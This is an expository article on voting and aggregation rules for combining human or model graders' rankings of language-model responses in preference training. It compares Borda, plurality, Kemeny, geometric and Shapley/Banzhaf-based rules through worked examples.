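# Combining graders' rankings of model outputs: positional and semivalue rules, their reliability and their manipulability

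## Why graders' rankings need a rule to combine them

Rank aggregation means combining several rankings of the same items into one. Elections are the oldest case, and the theory dates to the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet studied particular voting procedures. Developers of language models face the same problem when several people or models rank the same AI outputs and training needs a single result. The rule used to combine the rankings determines which outputs the model will learn to imitate and which it will learn to avoid. Positional rules give an output points for its place in each ranking and add them up. Semivalue rules come from cooperative game theory and credit each member of a group with its average contribution to smaller groups of the other members.

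### From a prompt to a training example

A developer gives a model a prompt and samples several answers, called *responses*, with enough randomness that they differ. A *grader*, which can be a person or another model, ranks the responses from best to worst, either directly or by scoring them. The developer then turns the ranking into *preference pairs*, training examples that mark one response as preferred to another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pairs train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model.

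In an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT, graders ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields thirty-six, and OpenAI trained the reward model on all of them. The graders agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That is a fair amount of agreement, since random choices would match half the time, but they still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

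Some developers now use a single model as the judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of language models, describes sampling four responses per prompt, having one judge model score them, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar procedure in which the developers ranked four candidates by a composite of the judge's scores, the language of the model's reasoning, and the length of the reasoning and the response. Even with one judge, they had to choose how to weight these components.

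Several judges tend to do better than one. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) had language models rank one another's answers to each question, then combined the rankings using different voting rules. The combined rankings matched human rankings more closely than individual models' judgements did. The Kemeny rule, which picks the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the graders, gave the closest and steadiest match.

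### Five graders and four responses

Suppose that five graders rank four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, as follows.

| Graders | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |
| 5 | C | B | D | A |

A list like this, of all the graders' rankings of the same responses, is a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns a profile into either a combined order or a single winner. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the first kind of rule a social welfare function and the second a social choice function. The difference matters somewhat in training, because a preference pair needs a rejected response as well as a preferred one, and a rule that picks only a winner doesn't identify which response to reject.

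The case for A is that a majority of graders prefer it to each of the other responses. Graders 1, 2 and 3 prefer A to B, while graders 4 and 5 prefer B. A also wins three to two against C and against D. A response that wins all of these pairwise comparisons is called a *Condorcet winner*. If the developer picks A, no majority of graders can object that they preferred a particular other response.

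The argument for B is that all the graders rank it highly, with one putting it first and the other four putting it second. Four of the five prefer it to C, and all five prefer it to D. It loses only to A, and that result would reverse if one grader changed their mind. Two graders rank A last, so a developer who trains on A as the preferred response is training the model to do what 40% of the graders liked least.

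*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how a rule that favours breadth picks the compromise to which no group of graders strongly objects, rather than a response with a narrower majority behind it. The classic complaint is that such rules favour bland responses over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. The rankings alone cannot settle whether A or B should count as the best training example, because they don't record how strong each preference is. The profile is the same whether graders 1 to 3 think A barely better than B while graders 4 and 5 find A appalling, or graders 1 to 3 think A far better and the other two like it only a little less than the rest. B looks like the sensible choice in the first case, and A in the second.

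Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, found a comparable split in real judgements. Twenty Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, judged by three participants. The responses labelled A won the most prompts, 57 against 36 for those labelled B, but B received more acceptances overall, 220 against 212. The study is small, and with only three yes-or-no votes per response, many prompts must have had ties for first place, so A's lead in wins may partly depend on how ties were handled. The main finding does not depend on ties. On 79% of the prompts, a majority of participants accepted at least two of the responses, so any procedure that keeps a single winner discards a response that most of them found acceptable.

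A developer who trains on every grader's pairs at once still needs a rule to combine them. The five rankings yield thirty pairs, five of which compare A with B. Graders prefer A in three of those and B in two. A reward model has to give each response one score, so the fitting procedure will resolve the conflict by some rule, whether or not anyone chose it. (The usual procedure assumes a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.) Halpern and colleagues stress that when graders really disagree, fitting a reward model is a form of preference aggregation, and one that hides how it trades off their judgements. The conflict remains even if each grader contributes only a best and a worst response, as in the single-judge recipe, because graders 1 to 3 then submit A as the response to imitate and graders 4 and 5 submit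 it as the response to avoid.

### Error and difference of values

What combining the rankings should achieve depends largely on why graders 4 and 5 put A last. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of voting. On one view, some candidates really are better than others, each vote is a noisy estimate of their quality, and voting is meant to infer the truth. On the other, preferences are idiosyncratic, it makes no sense to model where they came from, and voting is meant to find the compromise that is best for the voters as a group.

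The first view suits a prompt that asks for the solution to an equation. If two of five graders mark the correct solution down, they have made a mistake, and the remedy is to ask more graders, provided that each is right more often than wrong and that they do not all make the same mistakes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that single graders agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on which of two summaries was better, while the most common label among three graders agreed with them 77% of the time.

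That gain is smaller than the pure error view would predict. If the graders had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, and equally often on every comparison, a majority of three would have agreed with the researchers about 81% of the time. So graders must have tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons. Perhaps some comparisons are hard for everybody. The researchers' own labels were also uncertain, since researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time in a separate check. Or graders and researchers may have wanted somewhat different things from a summary, in which case asking more graders of the same kind would not have closed the gap.

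*UtilityBench* (2026), which concerns how serious different model errors would be, found that human and model rankings came closer together as the researchers pooled more judgements on either side. This suggests that people and models share a good part of their standard, but pooling may not have removed only mistakes. According to the paper, different model families may emphasise different outcomes and sources of harm, and pooling reduces the influence of those emphases, which are closer to differences of outlook than to mistakes.

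Graders' values can differ even on questions that seem purely factual. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. 1957 refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 to the formation of Malaysia together with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Graders who prefer one answer to the other are not misreading anything, and a larger panel would only measure their disagreement more precisely.

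*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement between graders. Disagreement is *noise* when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or administrative mistakes, and developers should find the cause and fix it. It is *signal* when the task makes graders draw on their own beliefs and experience, and developers should record and study it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that factors such as underspecified tasks and response style accounted for most of it. Some of this disagreement is hard to class as either noise or signal, since two graders who read a vague prompt differently may hold the same values and make no mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some answers express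 no underlying preference, because the grader had none and the form required a choice.

Developers can remove visible mistakes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filtered out logically inconsistent labels but kept cases in which two annotators agreed on the better response and disagreed about whether the other was normal or bad. A single ranking from a single grader is never inconsistent in this way, so developers can't tell from grader 4's ranking alone whether it is careless.

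Taken together, the five rankings show that nearly all the disagreement is about A, whose position ranges from first to last. Four graders order the other responses B, C, D, and the fifth only swaps B and C. Careless grading would tend to spread mistakes over all the pairs. Five rankings are too few to prove much, but a developer who kept seeing this pattern would do well to look at what A contains before deciding that two graders had made a mistake.

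The right rule depends on why the graders disagree. If the cause is error, a ranking far from all the others is probably a bad measurement, and a rule that gives it little influence will usually produce a more accurate result. If the cause is a difference in values, the same rule gives a minority too little influence. A rule designed to accommodate graders 4 and 5 makes sense if A offends them, but is a liability if they were simply tired.

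### What no rule can do

The diagnosis would be less pressing if some rule met every reasonable demand. Deciding each pair of responses by majority does not, because Condorcet found that it can produce cycles. If one grader ranks A above B above C, a second B above C above A, and a third C above A above B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no top response and no order to train on.

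Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents the result, no rule for ranking more than two alternatives can meet all five of these conditions: it works for every possible profile; it always returns an order, perhaps with ties; it ranks one alternative above another whenever everybody strictly does; it has no dictator, a single person whose strict preferences always prevail; and it ranks any two alternatives only by how people rank those two. Each condition seems mild, so every rule lacks something that a reasonable person might want.

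Majority decision on pairs does not guarantee an order. The Borda count, a positional rule with equal steps between places, fails the last demand, so the graders' opinion of C can affect whether A or B comes out ahead. The theorem covers a rule's behaviour over all possible profiles and does not imply a problem on each one. On the five-grader profile, for example, the majorities give the order A, B, C, D, with no cycle.

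Every rule has drawbacks, and they depend mostly on three properties. The first is how much weight the rule gives to first place. A has three first places and two last places, so it does very well under a rule that counts only first places and much less well under one that also counts low places. The second is how reliably the rule recovers the true order, if one exists, from graders who make mistakes. This varies with the number of graders and the kind of mistakes they make. The third is how easily someone can manipulate the result. Grader 4 wants B to win and might submit a dishonest ranking to help it, and an outsider who can add responses to the set may be able to change the outcome without ranking anything.

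## Positional rules: Borda, plurality and the weights between them

A positional rule gives a response wₖ points each time a grader ranks it kth among the m responses, then orders the responses by their total points. These *position weights* satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₘ, and w₁ must exceed wₘ because otherwise every response would tie.

The order in which a positional rule ranks the responses depends only on the relative sizes of the steps between its weights. Suppose that n graders rank the responses and a developer replaces every weight w with aw + b, where a is positive. A response whose total was S now has aS + nb. Multiplying by a positive number keeps larger totals larger, and adding the same nb to every total doesn't change their order. The same rule can therefore be written with different numbers. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), which combines several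 ranked lists of answers from a language model, counts Borda points from m down to 1. For the lists a, b, c and b, c, a, that gives a, b and c totals of 4, 5 and 3. Counting from m − 1 down to 0 gives 2, 3 and 1, and b wins either way.

The *Borda count* uses equally spaced weights, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four responses. *Plurality* gives one point for first place and zero for the rest. *Best-minus-worst* gives one point for first place, minus one for last place and zero for the places between. The *Dowdall rule*, which Nauru uses in elections, has weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The totals for the five-grader profile are as follows.

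| Rule | Weights | A | B | C | D | Top-heaviness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Best-minus-worst | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1/2 |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.42 | 2/3 |
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B wins under Borda, A wins under Dowdall and plurality, and best-minus-worst leaves A, B and C tied. The winner depends on x, the value of second place when the weights are rescaled so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0. A has three first places and two last places, so it gets 3 points. B has one first place and four second places, so it gets 1 + 4x. A therefore wins if x is below 1/2, and B wins if it is above. The value of third place doesn't affect this result, because neither A nor B ever comes third.

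The last column of the table gives 1 − x, the rule's *top-heaviness*, which is the share of the gap between first-place and last-place weight that lies between first and second place. It depends on the number of responses, m, as well as the rule. Borda's top-heaviness is 1/(m − 1), which is one eighth with nine responses. Dowdall's also falls as m grows, but only towards one half. With 100 responses, fiftieth place is worth about 1% of first place under Dowdall (after rescaling) and about 50% under Borda. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates*, show that Dowdall approaches plurality as the number of candidates grows, in the sense that the lower places lose almost all their value.

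### Borda as a count of pairwise wins

A grader who ranks a response in place j of m gives it m − j Borda points, one for each response ranked below it. A response's total Borda score is therefore the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, with each grader's comparisons counted separately. On the five-grader profile, A wins three comparisons against each of B, C and D, for a score of 9. B wins two against A, four against C and five against D, for a score of 11.

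The calculation also shows how a Condorcet winner can lose under Borda. A is the Condorcet winner, but only by bare majorities. Borda counts the size of each majority, and B's large wins over C and D more than make up for its narrow loss to A. A Condorcet winner can't come last, however, because it wins more than n/2 comparisons against each of the m − 1 other responses, which puts its score above the average Borda score of n(m − 1)/2. By the same argument, a response that loses to every other response by majority can't come first.

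*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a starker example. Three of five people rank blue above red above green, and the other two rank red above green above blue. A majority ranks blue first, yet red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. The paper treats this as a problem for RLHF because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward learning with a Bradley–Terry model in effect ranks responses by Borda score.

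If every grader compares every pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranks the responses by their number of wins. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had. Since all the responses face the same opponents equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. A reward model that could score A, B, C and D freely would put B first.

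Developers can change this without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues observe that many developers reduce each pair to the majority's label before training and discard the size of the majority as noise. On the five-grader profile, A would then have three wins, B two, C one and D none, so the reward model would put A first.

### Reinforcement and the Kemeny rule

The best-known theoretical argument for adding up points rests on a condition called *reinforcement*, or consistency. If a rule picks B for each of two groups of graders, it would be strange for it to pick A for the two groups combined. Reinforcement requires that if any outputs win in both groups, exactly those outputs win in the combined group. Positional rules satisfy this condition because points add up, so if B has the highest total in each group, it also has the highest total overall.

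Smith in 1973 and Young in 1975 proved the converse. In the version given in *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024), positional rules are the only ones that satisfy reinforcement, anonymity, neutrality and continuity together. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which grader submitted which ranking, and neutrality means that the names of the responses don't matter. Continuity means roughly that enough copies of one group's rankings will outweigh any other group. These three conditions are mild, so it is mainly reinforcement that rules out other methods. A developer who wants separate batches to agree with the pooled result therefore has little choice but to use position weights.

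The Kemeny rule satisfies reinforcement when the result is an order but not when it is only a winner, so it is not a counterexample. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) describes it as a points system for whole orders. For each pair of responses, an order gains a point from every grader whose ranking agrees with it and loses a point for every grader whose ranking doesn't. The order with the most points wins, and this is also the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements. These points also add up across groups, which is why the rule satisfies reinforcement for orders.

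Suppose three graders in a batch of five rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the Kemeny order is A, B, C. In another batch of ten, three rank B, A, C, four rank A, C, B and three rank C, B, A. The majorities now form a cycle: A beats C by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and B beats A by 6 to 4. The Kemeny rule overrides the smallest majority, B over A, which gives the order A, C, B. A comes first in both batches, but when the developer pools them, B comes first, beating both A and C by 8 to 7. Reinforcement for orders still holds, because it applies only when the batches have a Kemeny order in common, and these two do not.

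Under the Kemeny rule, an athlete who came first in every category could fail to come first overall. Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019), in *How Should We Score Athletes and Candidates*, consider this perhaps the rule's most damning fault for sports. It matters less to a developer who collects all the rankings before combining them, and in return the rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) sets out a theorem of Young and Levenglick that the Kemeny rule is the only neutral rule for orders that respects majorities in this way and satisfies reinforcement.

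On the five-grader profile, the Kemeny order is A, B, C, D, which has 7 disagreements with the graders, while the Borda order, B, A, C, D, has 8. The two rules can differ much more. In a seven-voter example of Lederer's, they rank three of the alternatives in exactly opposite orders. The Kemeny order is hard to compute for long lists. A computer can check all 24 possible orders of four responses, or all 362,880 orders of nine, but the number soon becomes too large, and no known method is fast in every case.

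### Geometric scoring rules

Reinforcement leads to position weights but doesn't determine which ones to use. Kondratev and colleagues narrow the choice by considering what happens when a competitor drops out. Their example is the women's pursuit in the 2014/15 Biathlon World Cup, where Kaisa Mäkäräinen beat Darya Domracheva by 348 points to 347. Four years later, the athlete in tenth place lost her results for doping. Domracheva moved up a place in one race, which tied the totals at 348, and she won the tie-break because she had more wins.

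No positional rule can prevent every such reversal. Fishburn proved that, for any weights that decrease from place to place, there is a set of results in which removing one competitor reverses the order of all the others. Kondratev and colleagues therefore set a much weaker requirement, which covers only a competitor that comes last in every ranking (a *unanimous loser*) or first in every ranking (a *unanimous winner*). A unanimous loser must come last overall, a unanimous winner must come first, and removing either must leave the order of the rest unchanged. Such competitors provide no information about how the others compare.

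Each condition is easy to satisfy separately. Biathlon handles unanimous losers properly, because it drops the last weight when there are fewer athletes, but it doesn't do the same for unanimous winners. In a 2013/14 event, Gabriela Soukalová won both races, Nadezhda Skardino had 72 points and Franziska Hildebrand had 71. If officials had disqualified Soukalová, everyone would have moved up a place in both races, and Hildebrand would have passed Skardino by 77 to 76.

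Satisfying both conditions almost fixes the weights. Take four responses and set the last weight to 0, the one above it to 1 and the one above that to 1 + p, so that the steps going up are 1 and p. If there is a unanimous loser, the other three responses get the top three weights, and if there is a unanimous winner, they get the bottom three. Removing the loser or the winner must not change the order of the others, so both sets of three weights must be shifted and rescaled versions of the weights for three responses, and therefore of each other. The lower step is p in the top set and 1 in the bottom set, so the scale factor is p. The upper step in the bottom set is p, so the upper step in the top set must be p², which makes the first weight 1 + p + p². In general, each step is p times the one below it, which gives the *geometric scoring rules*.

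When p is 1, the steps are equal and the rule is Borda. As p grows, the rule approaches an Olympic medal table, which counts first places and uses second places only to break ties, and so on down. As p shrinks towards 0, it approaches a rule that picks the response with the fewest last places. On the five-grader profile, B wins by 11 to 9 when p is 1. When p is 2, the weights are 7, 3, 1 and 0, and A wins by 21 to 19. They tie when p² = 1 + p, or p is about 1.62. A developer who accepts both conditions therefore still has to choose p, and on this profile B wins if p is below the tie value and A wins if it is above.

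A further condition is that if every grader ranked from worst to best by mistake, a rule should not pick the same sole winner as it would from the correct rankings. Kondratev and colleagues prove that Borda is the only positional rule that meets this condition together with either of the two conditions about unanimous winners and losers.

### Dominated responses and clones

Most responses that are added or removed are not ranked last by every grader, and the five-grader profile shows how much they can affect the result. If the graders compare only A and B, A wins by three to two. Adding C gives a Borda tie at 6 points each. Adding D then makes B win by 11 to 9, even though every grader ranks D below both B and C. No grader's preference between A and B changed. Graders 4 and 5 put D between B and A, which widened B's lead over A in their rankings, while graders 1 to 3 put D below both, which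 left the difference between A and B in their rankings unchanged.

B, C and D are also *clones*. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives a definition that goes back to Tideman, under which a set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks anything outside the set between two of its members. A is always first or last, so it never comes between B, C and D. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing clones never changes whether the winner comes from the set or, if it doesn't, which outsider wins. Borda fails this test, since A wins when B is the only other candidate but loses when C and D are added. The definition depends only on the rankings, so three responses can be clones even if they have no sentence in common.

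Plurality has the opposite problem, because clones take first places from each other. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Trump is the first choice of 40% of voters, Kasich of 35% and Rubio of 25%, and Rubio's supporters prefer Kasich to Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. Adding similar responses therefore tends to hurt responses of that kind under plurality, but can help them under Borda.

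*Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) shows that the Borda effect can overturn a majority of any size if there are enough inferior variants. In an example from *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring, 2023), 99% of voters rank a first and b second, with a hundred other candidates below. The remaining 1% rank b first and a last. Out of every 100 voters, 99 put a one place above b and one puts b 101 places above a, so b wins.

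Borda's sensitivity to near-duplicates matters in practice for language models. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that a model's response, or a whole model, is easy to copy and change slightly. Even without copying, samples from one model often resemble each other. Halpern and colleagues report that standard Bradley–Terry reward learning isn't robust to near-duplicates either, as one would expect from its connection with Borda.

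Klaus Nehring, an economist at the University of California, Davis, proposes the *Pluri-Borda rule* as a remedy. Borda scores a response by its average performance against all the responses in the set, with equal weight on each opponent. Pluri-Borda instead weights each opponent by the share of graders who rank it first. A dominated response is nobody's first choice, so it has zero weight as an opponent. A response's score is the chance that one randomly chosen grader prefers it to a second randomly chosen grader's favourite, with half a win if it is that favourite. On the five-grader profile, A scores 0.54 and B 0.50, and removing D changes neither score.

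Nehring acknowledges that the remedy has drawbacks. It protects fully only against clones that tie with one another by majority, and it can still pass over a Condorcet winner. It can also penalise a response for being ranked higher. Suppose that 52 of 100 graders rank A, B, C, 23 rank B, C, A and 25 rank C, B, A. B wins under Pluri-Borda, largely because it does so much better than A against C. If the last 25 graders move B up to first place, C becomes dominated and stops counting, and A wins by 52 to 48. Nehring argues that the change in the rankings also changed which comparisons were informative. That is reasonable in theory, but a developer might find it hard to explain to the graders who moved B up.

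### How much the lower places should count

Maskin defends Borda by arguing that the lower places carry information about how strong a preference is. Suppose we know only that a grader's values for x, y and z come from some distribution that treats the three alike. The expected gap between x and y is then larger if the grader puts z between them. Arrow's condition prevents a rule from using this information, because it allows only the relative ranking of x and y to matter. Maskin relaxes the condition so that the number of responses between x and y can also count, and proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that meets the relaxed condition and several standard ones. On this view, B deserves its win over A in the five-grader profile because graders 1 to 3 put nothing between A and B, while grader 4 put two responses between them and grader 5 put one.

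Nehring's examples are an objection to this inference, because adding variants of a response can widen the gap without anyone's preferences becoming stronger. How serious this is depends on where the responses came from. If they are independent samples from one model, the share of the others that a grader ranks below a response estimates how often that grader would prefer it to a fresh sample. More samples make the estimate more accurate, and near-duplicates reflect what the model often produces. If someone selected the responses, or if they come from several models, the number of responses ranked between A and B may reflect the selection more than the graders' preferences.

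Nehring also gives an argument for Borda over other positional rules. If one response beats another by majority and also does better against every third response, Borda never picks the weaker of the two. Nehring proves that every positional rule with different weights sometimes does. Cheng and colleagues also find an advantage for Borda. They represent voters and candidates as points in a space, where voters prefer nearer candidates, and divide the winner's total distance from the voters by the smallest total distance of any candidate. If the candidates are a random sample of the voters, the expected ratio stays below a fixed limit under Borda however many candidates there are, but has no such limit under plurality or Dowdall. Borda loses this advantage when an adversary chooses the candidates, because its ratio can then also grow with their number.

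Some developers choose Borda for the more practical reason that it removes differences in how judges use the scoring scale. *CLIP-CC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of video descriptions, used it to combine five judge models' verdicts on 17 systems, because the judges used different parts of the scale but ordered the systems consistently. Any positional rule would remove these differences, since it uses only ranks. The judges also agreed so closely on the order that most reasonable weights would probably have given much the same leaderboard.

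The argument for steeper weights is that Borda makes all steps between adjacent places equal, while judges may see larger differences in quality near the top. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which used Borda points with model judges, lists this among the method's limitations. If they do, the right weights depend on how quality is distributed. Kondratev and colleagues cite a theorem that makes this precise. Suppose each grader's values for the responses are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution treats the responses alike. Then the rule that picks the response with the highest expected total value is positional, and each place should be worth the average value of the response in that place. *Optimal Voting* (2026) derives a similar result from Young's theorem.

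When values are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, those averages are evenly spaced and Borda is the best rule. If most responses are mediocre and a few are excellent, the step at the top should be larger. With an exponential distribution, for example, the steps from the top down are in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, and so on. The Shapley value produces the same steps from a ranking. With four responses, these steps give a top-heaviness of 6/11, just enough for A to win.

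The weights also depend on what the developer values. Kondratev and colleagues computed weights from six men's 100-metre races in 2015, on a scale where first place is worth 100 and eighth is worth 0. Second place was worth 73 if the organiser cared about average times, and 51 if the organiser highly valued exceptional ones. Developers whose graders also give scores could estimate weights in the same way. But the theorem assumes that graders' values are independent, so it does not cover graders who make noisy judgements of one true quality.

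Steeper weights also reduce the effect of careless grading in the lower places. A grader who has found the best response may not think hard about which of the last two is worse, but under Borda that choice counts as much as the choice between first and second. If graders 4 and 5 had each swapped their last two responses, D and A, A would have gained two points and tied with B at 11. The swaps would not have changed the plurality result. The lower places may also not matter, for instance if the developer will train only on the winner. Nehring replies that the rankings alone can't justify extra weight for first place, which requires outside knowledge of how strongly people tend to prefer their favourites. Developers often have some of this knowledge, or can get it by asking graders to repeat part of their work.

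With steep weights, the response that most graders rank last can win. If two of five graders put A first and the other three put it last, but split their first places between B, C and D, A wins under plurality. Borda raised this problem in the eighteenth century as an objection to plurality elections. Kondratev and colleagues show that a geometric rule never puts a majority's last choice first if p is at most 1, but sometimes does for any higher p. The Borda rule (p = 1) is therefore the most top-heavy geometric rule that never does this.

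## Semivalue rules: Shapley and Banzhaf weightings of a ranking

With a semivalue rule, a developer decides how much a set of responses is worth, then credits each response with the value it adds to sets of the other responses. These credits determine the position weights, so the developer doesn't choose directly how many points second place gets.

### Cooperative games and semivalues

A *cooperative game* is a set of players together with a worth, v(S), for every coalition S of those players. The empty coalition has a worth of zero. The *marginal contribution* of player i to a coalition S that doesn't include i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount by which the worth changes when i joins. A semivalue is a weighted average of these contributions:

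value of i = Σ pₛ × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that don't include i, and s is the number of players in S. The weights pₛ can't be negative, they add up to 1 over all these coalitions, and they depend only on a coalition's size. With m players, the two best-known semivalues use these weights:

- Shapley: pₛ = s!(m − s − 1)!/m!
- Banzhaf: pₛ = 1/2^(m − 1)

The Shapley weight of a coalition of the other players is the probability of drawing it by picking a size from 0 to m − 1 uniformly at random, then picking a coalition of that size uniformly at random. The Banzhaf weight is the probability of drawing it by tossing a fair coin for each of the other players to decide whether they join.

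Laruelle and Merlin (2002), in *Different least square values, different rankings*, give the example of a car dealer who wants to promote the best of three salesmen. Working alone, Andrew sells 2.8 cars a day, John 2.6 and Robert 1.6. John and Robert together sell 8.8, Robert and Andrew 7.2, John and Andrew 7.0, and all three sell 10. Andrew sells the most alone, but Robert adds the most to the other two, raising their sales by 3.0, against 2.8 for John and 1.2 for Andrew. The Shapley value puts John first with 3.7, ahead of Robert with 3.3 and Andrew with 3.0. All three criteria are semivalues. Sales alone put all the weight on the empty coalition, sales added to the other two put it all on the coalition of everybody else, and the Shapley value spreads it over coalitions of every size.

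The three Shapley values add up to 10, the number of cars the whole team sells. Shapley values always add up to the team's total, a property called *efficiency*. If the salesmen arrive one at a time in a random order, and each is credited with the rise in sales when he arrives, the credits add up to 10 in every order. The Shapley value is each salesman's average credit over all the orders, so these averages also add up to 10. The Banzhaf values are 4.2 for John, 3.8 for Robert and 3.5 for Andrew, which add up to 11.5.

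Four axioms define the family of semivalues. *Linearity* means that if we add two games together, each player's values add up too. *Anonymity* means that players' names don't matter. The third axiom requires that if every coalition is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone, each player gets exactly what it is worth alone. *Positivity* means that nobody gets a negative value if adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. The axioms don't require efficiency, and Laruelle and Merlin note that Shapley is the only semivalue that has it.

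Efficiency matters when there is a fixed sum to divide, such as a bonus, but it matters less for ranking. As Laruelle and Merlin point out, adding the same amount to every player's value can make any semivalue sum to the right total without changing the order. A developer who only wants to rank responses therefore needs a reason other than efficiency to prefer Shapley to Banzhaf.

### The best-of-set game

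A ranking orders individual responses but does not assign a worth to sets of them. Computing Shapley or Banzhaf values requires choosing a game, which assigns those worths, and different games can produce different weights from the same ranking.

One natural choice is the *best-of-set game*, in which a set of responses is worth as much as its best member in one grader's ranking. It suits a product that generates several responses and shows the user the best. Suppose worth drops by the same amount from each place to the next, so with four responses, first place is worth 4, second 3, third 2 and fourth 1.

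Take the response in second place. It adds nothing to any set that already contains the first-placed response. That leaves four sets to which it can add something:

- It adds 3 to the empty set.
- It adds 1 to the set that contains only the third-placed response.
- It adds 2 to the set that contains only the fourth-placed response.
- It adds 1 to the set that contains both the third-placed and the fourth-placed response.

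Banzhaf weights each set by 1/8, which gives 7/8, or 0.875. Shapley weights the empty set by 1/4 and the other three by 1/12, which gives 3/4 + 4/12, or 1.083.

A quicker way to get all the weights is to count the worth of a set in steps. The kth step from the top separates place k from place k + 1, and the last step separates last place from an empty set. A set has step k if it contains at least one of the top k responses, so a response adds step k if it is in the top k and the set contains none of the others in the top k.

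Of the responses in places k and k + 1, only the one in place k can add step k. Neither can add any step above step k, and both are equally likely to add each step below it. The gap between their weights is therefore the chance that a random coalition contains none of the k − 1 other responses in the top k.

Under Shapley, the gap between the weights of places k and k + 1 is 1/k, the chance that a given response arrives first of k responses in a random order. Under Banzhaf, the gap is 1/2^(k − 1), the chance that k − 1 other responses are all left out when a fair coin toss decides whether each is included. With four responses, the gaps from the top down are therefore 1, 1/2, 1/3 under Shapley and 1, 1/2, 1/4 under Banzhaf. The last-placed response adds something only to the empty set, so its weight is 1/4 under Shapley and 1/8 under Banzhaf.

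Semivalues are linear, so if a set's total worth is the sum of its worths in the graders' separate games, a response's value is the sum of its values in those games. Each of those values depends only on the response's place in that grader's ranking, so adding them gives a positional rule. The totals for the five-grader profile follow, with Borda and plurality for comparison.

| Rule | Weights | A | B | C | D | Top-heaviness |
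|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Shapley | 2.083, 1.083, 0.583, 0.25 | 6.75 | 6.42 | 4.92 | 1.92 | 0.55 |
| Banzhaf | 1.875, 0.875, 0.375, 0.125 | 5.88 | 5.38 | 3.88 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A wins narrowly under both Shapley and Banzhaf, because their top-heaviness is only just above one half, the value at which A and B tie. The Shapley totals add up to 20, because each of the five graders values the full set at 4 points.

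Shapley and Banzhaf differ only in the step between third and fourth place, which is 1/3 under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf. This difference can change which output ranks higher. Suppose two of seven graders put X first and the other five put it last, while one puts Y first and the other six put it third. Shapley puts Y ahead by 5.58 to 5.42, and Banzhaf puts X ahead by 4.38 to 4.13.

The difference grows with the number of responses. If we rescale the weights so that first place out of nine is worth 1 and last place 0, fifth place is worth 0.5 under Borda, 0.23 under Shapley and 0.06 under Banzhaf. A developer who uses Banzhaf on long lists nearly ignores how the graders ordered the lower half.

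### How likely the other responses are to be present

In the Banzhaf value, each other response joins with probability 1/2, but this can be replaced by any probability q. The chance that k − 1 of them all stay out is then (1 − q)^(k − 1), so each step is 1/(1 − q) times the one below it. These are the geometric scoring rules with p = 1/(1 − q), which run from Borda when q is 0 to plurality when q is 1. Banzhaf, with q = 1/2, has p = 2.

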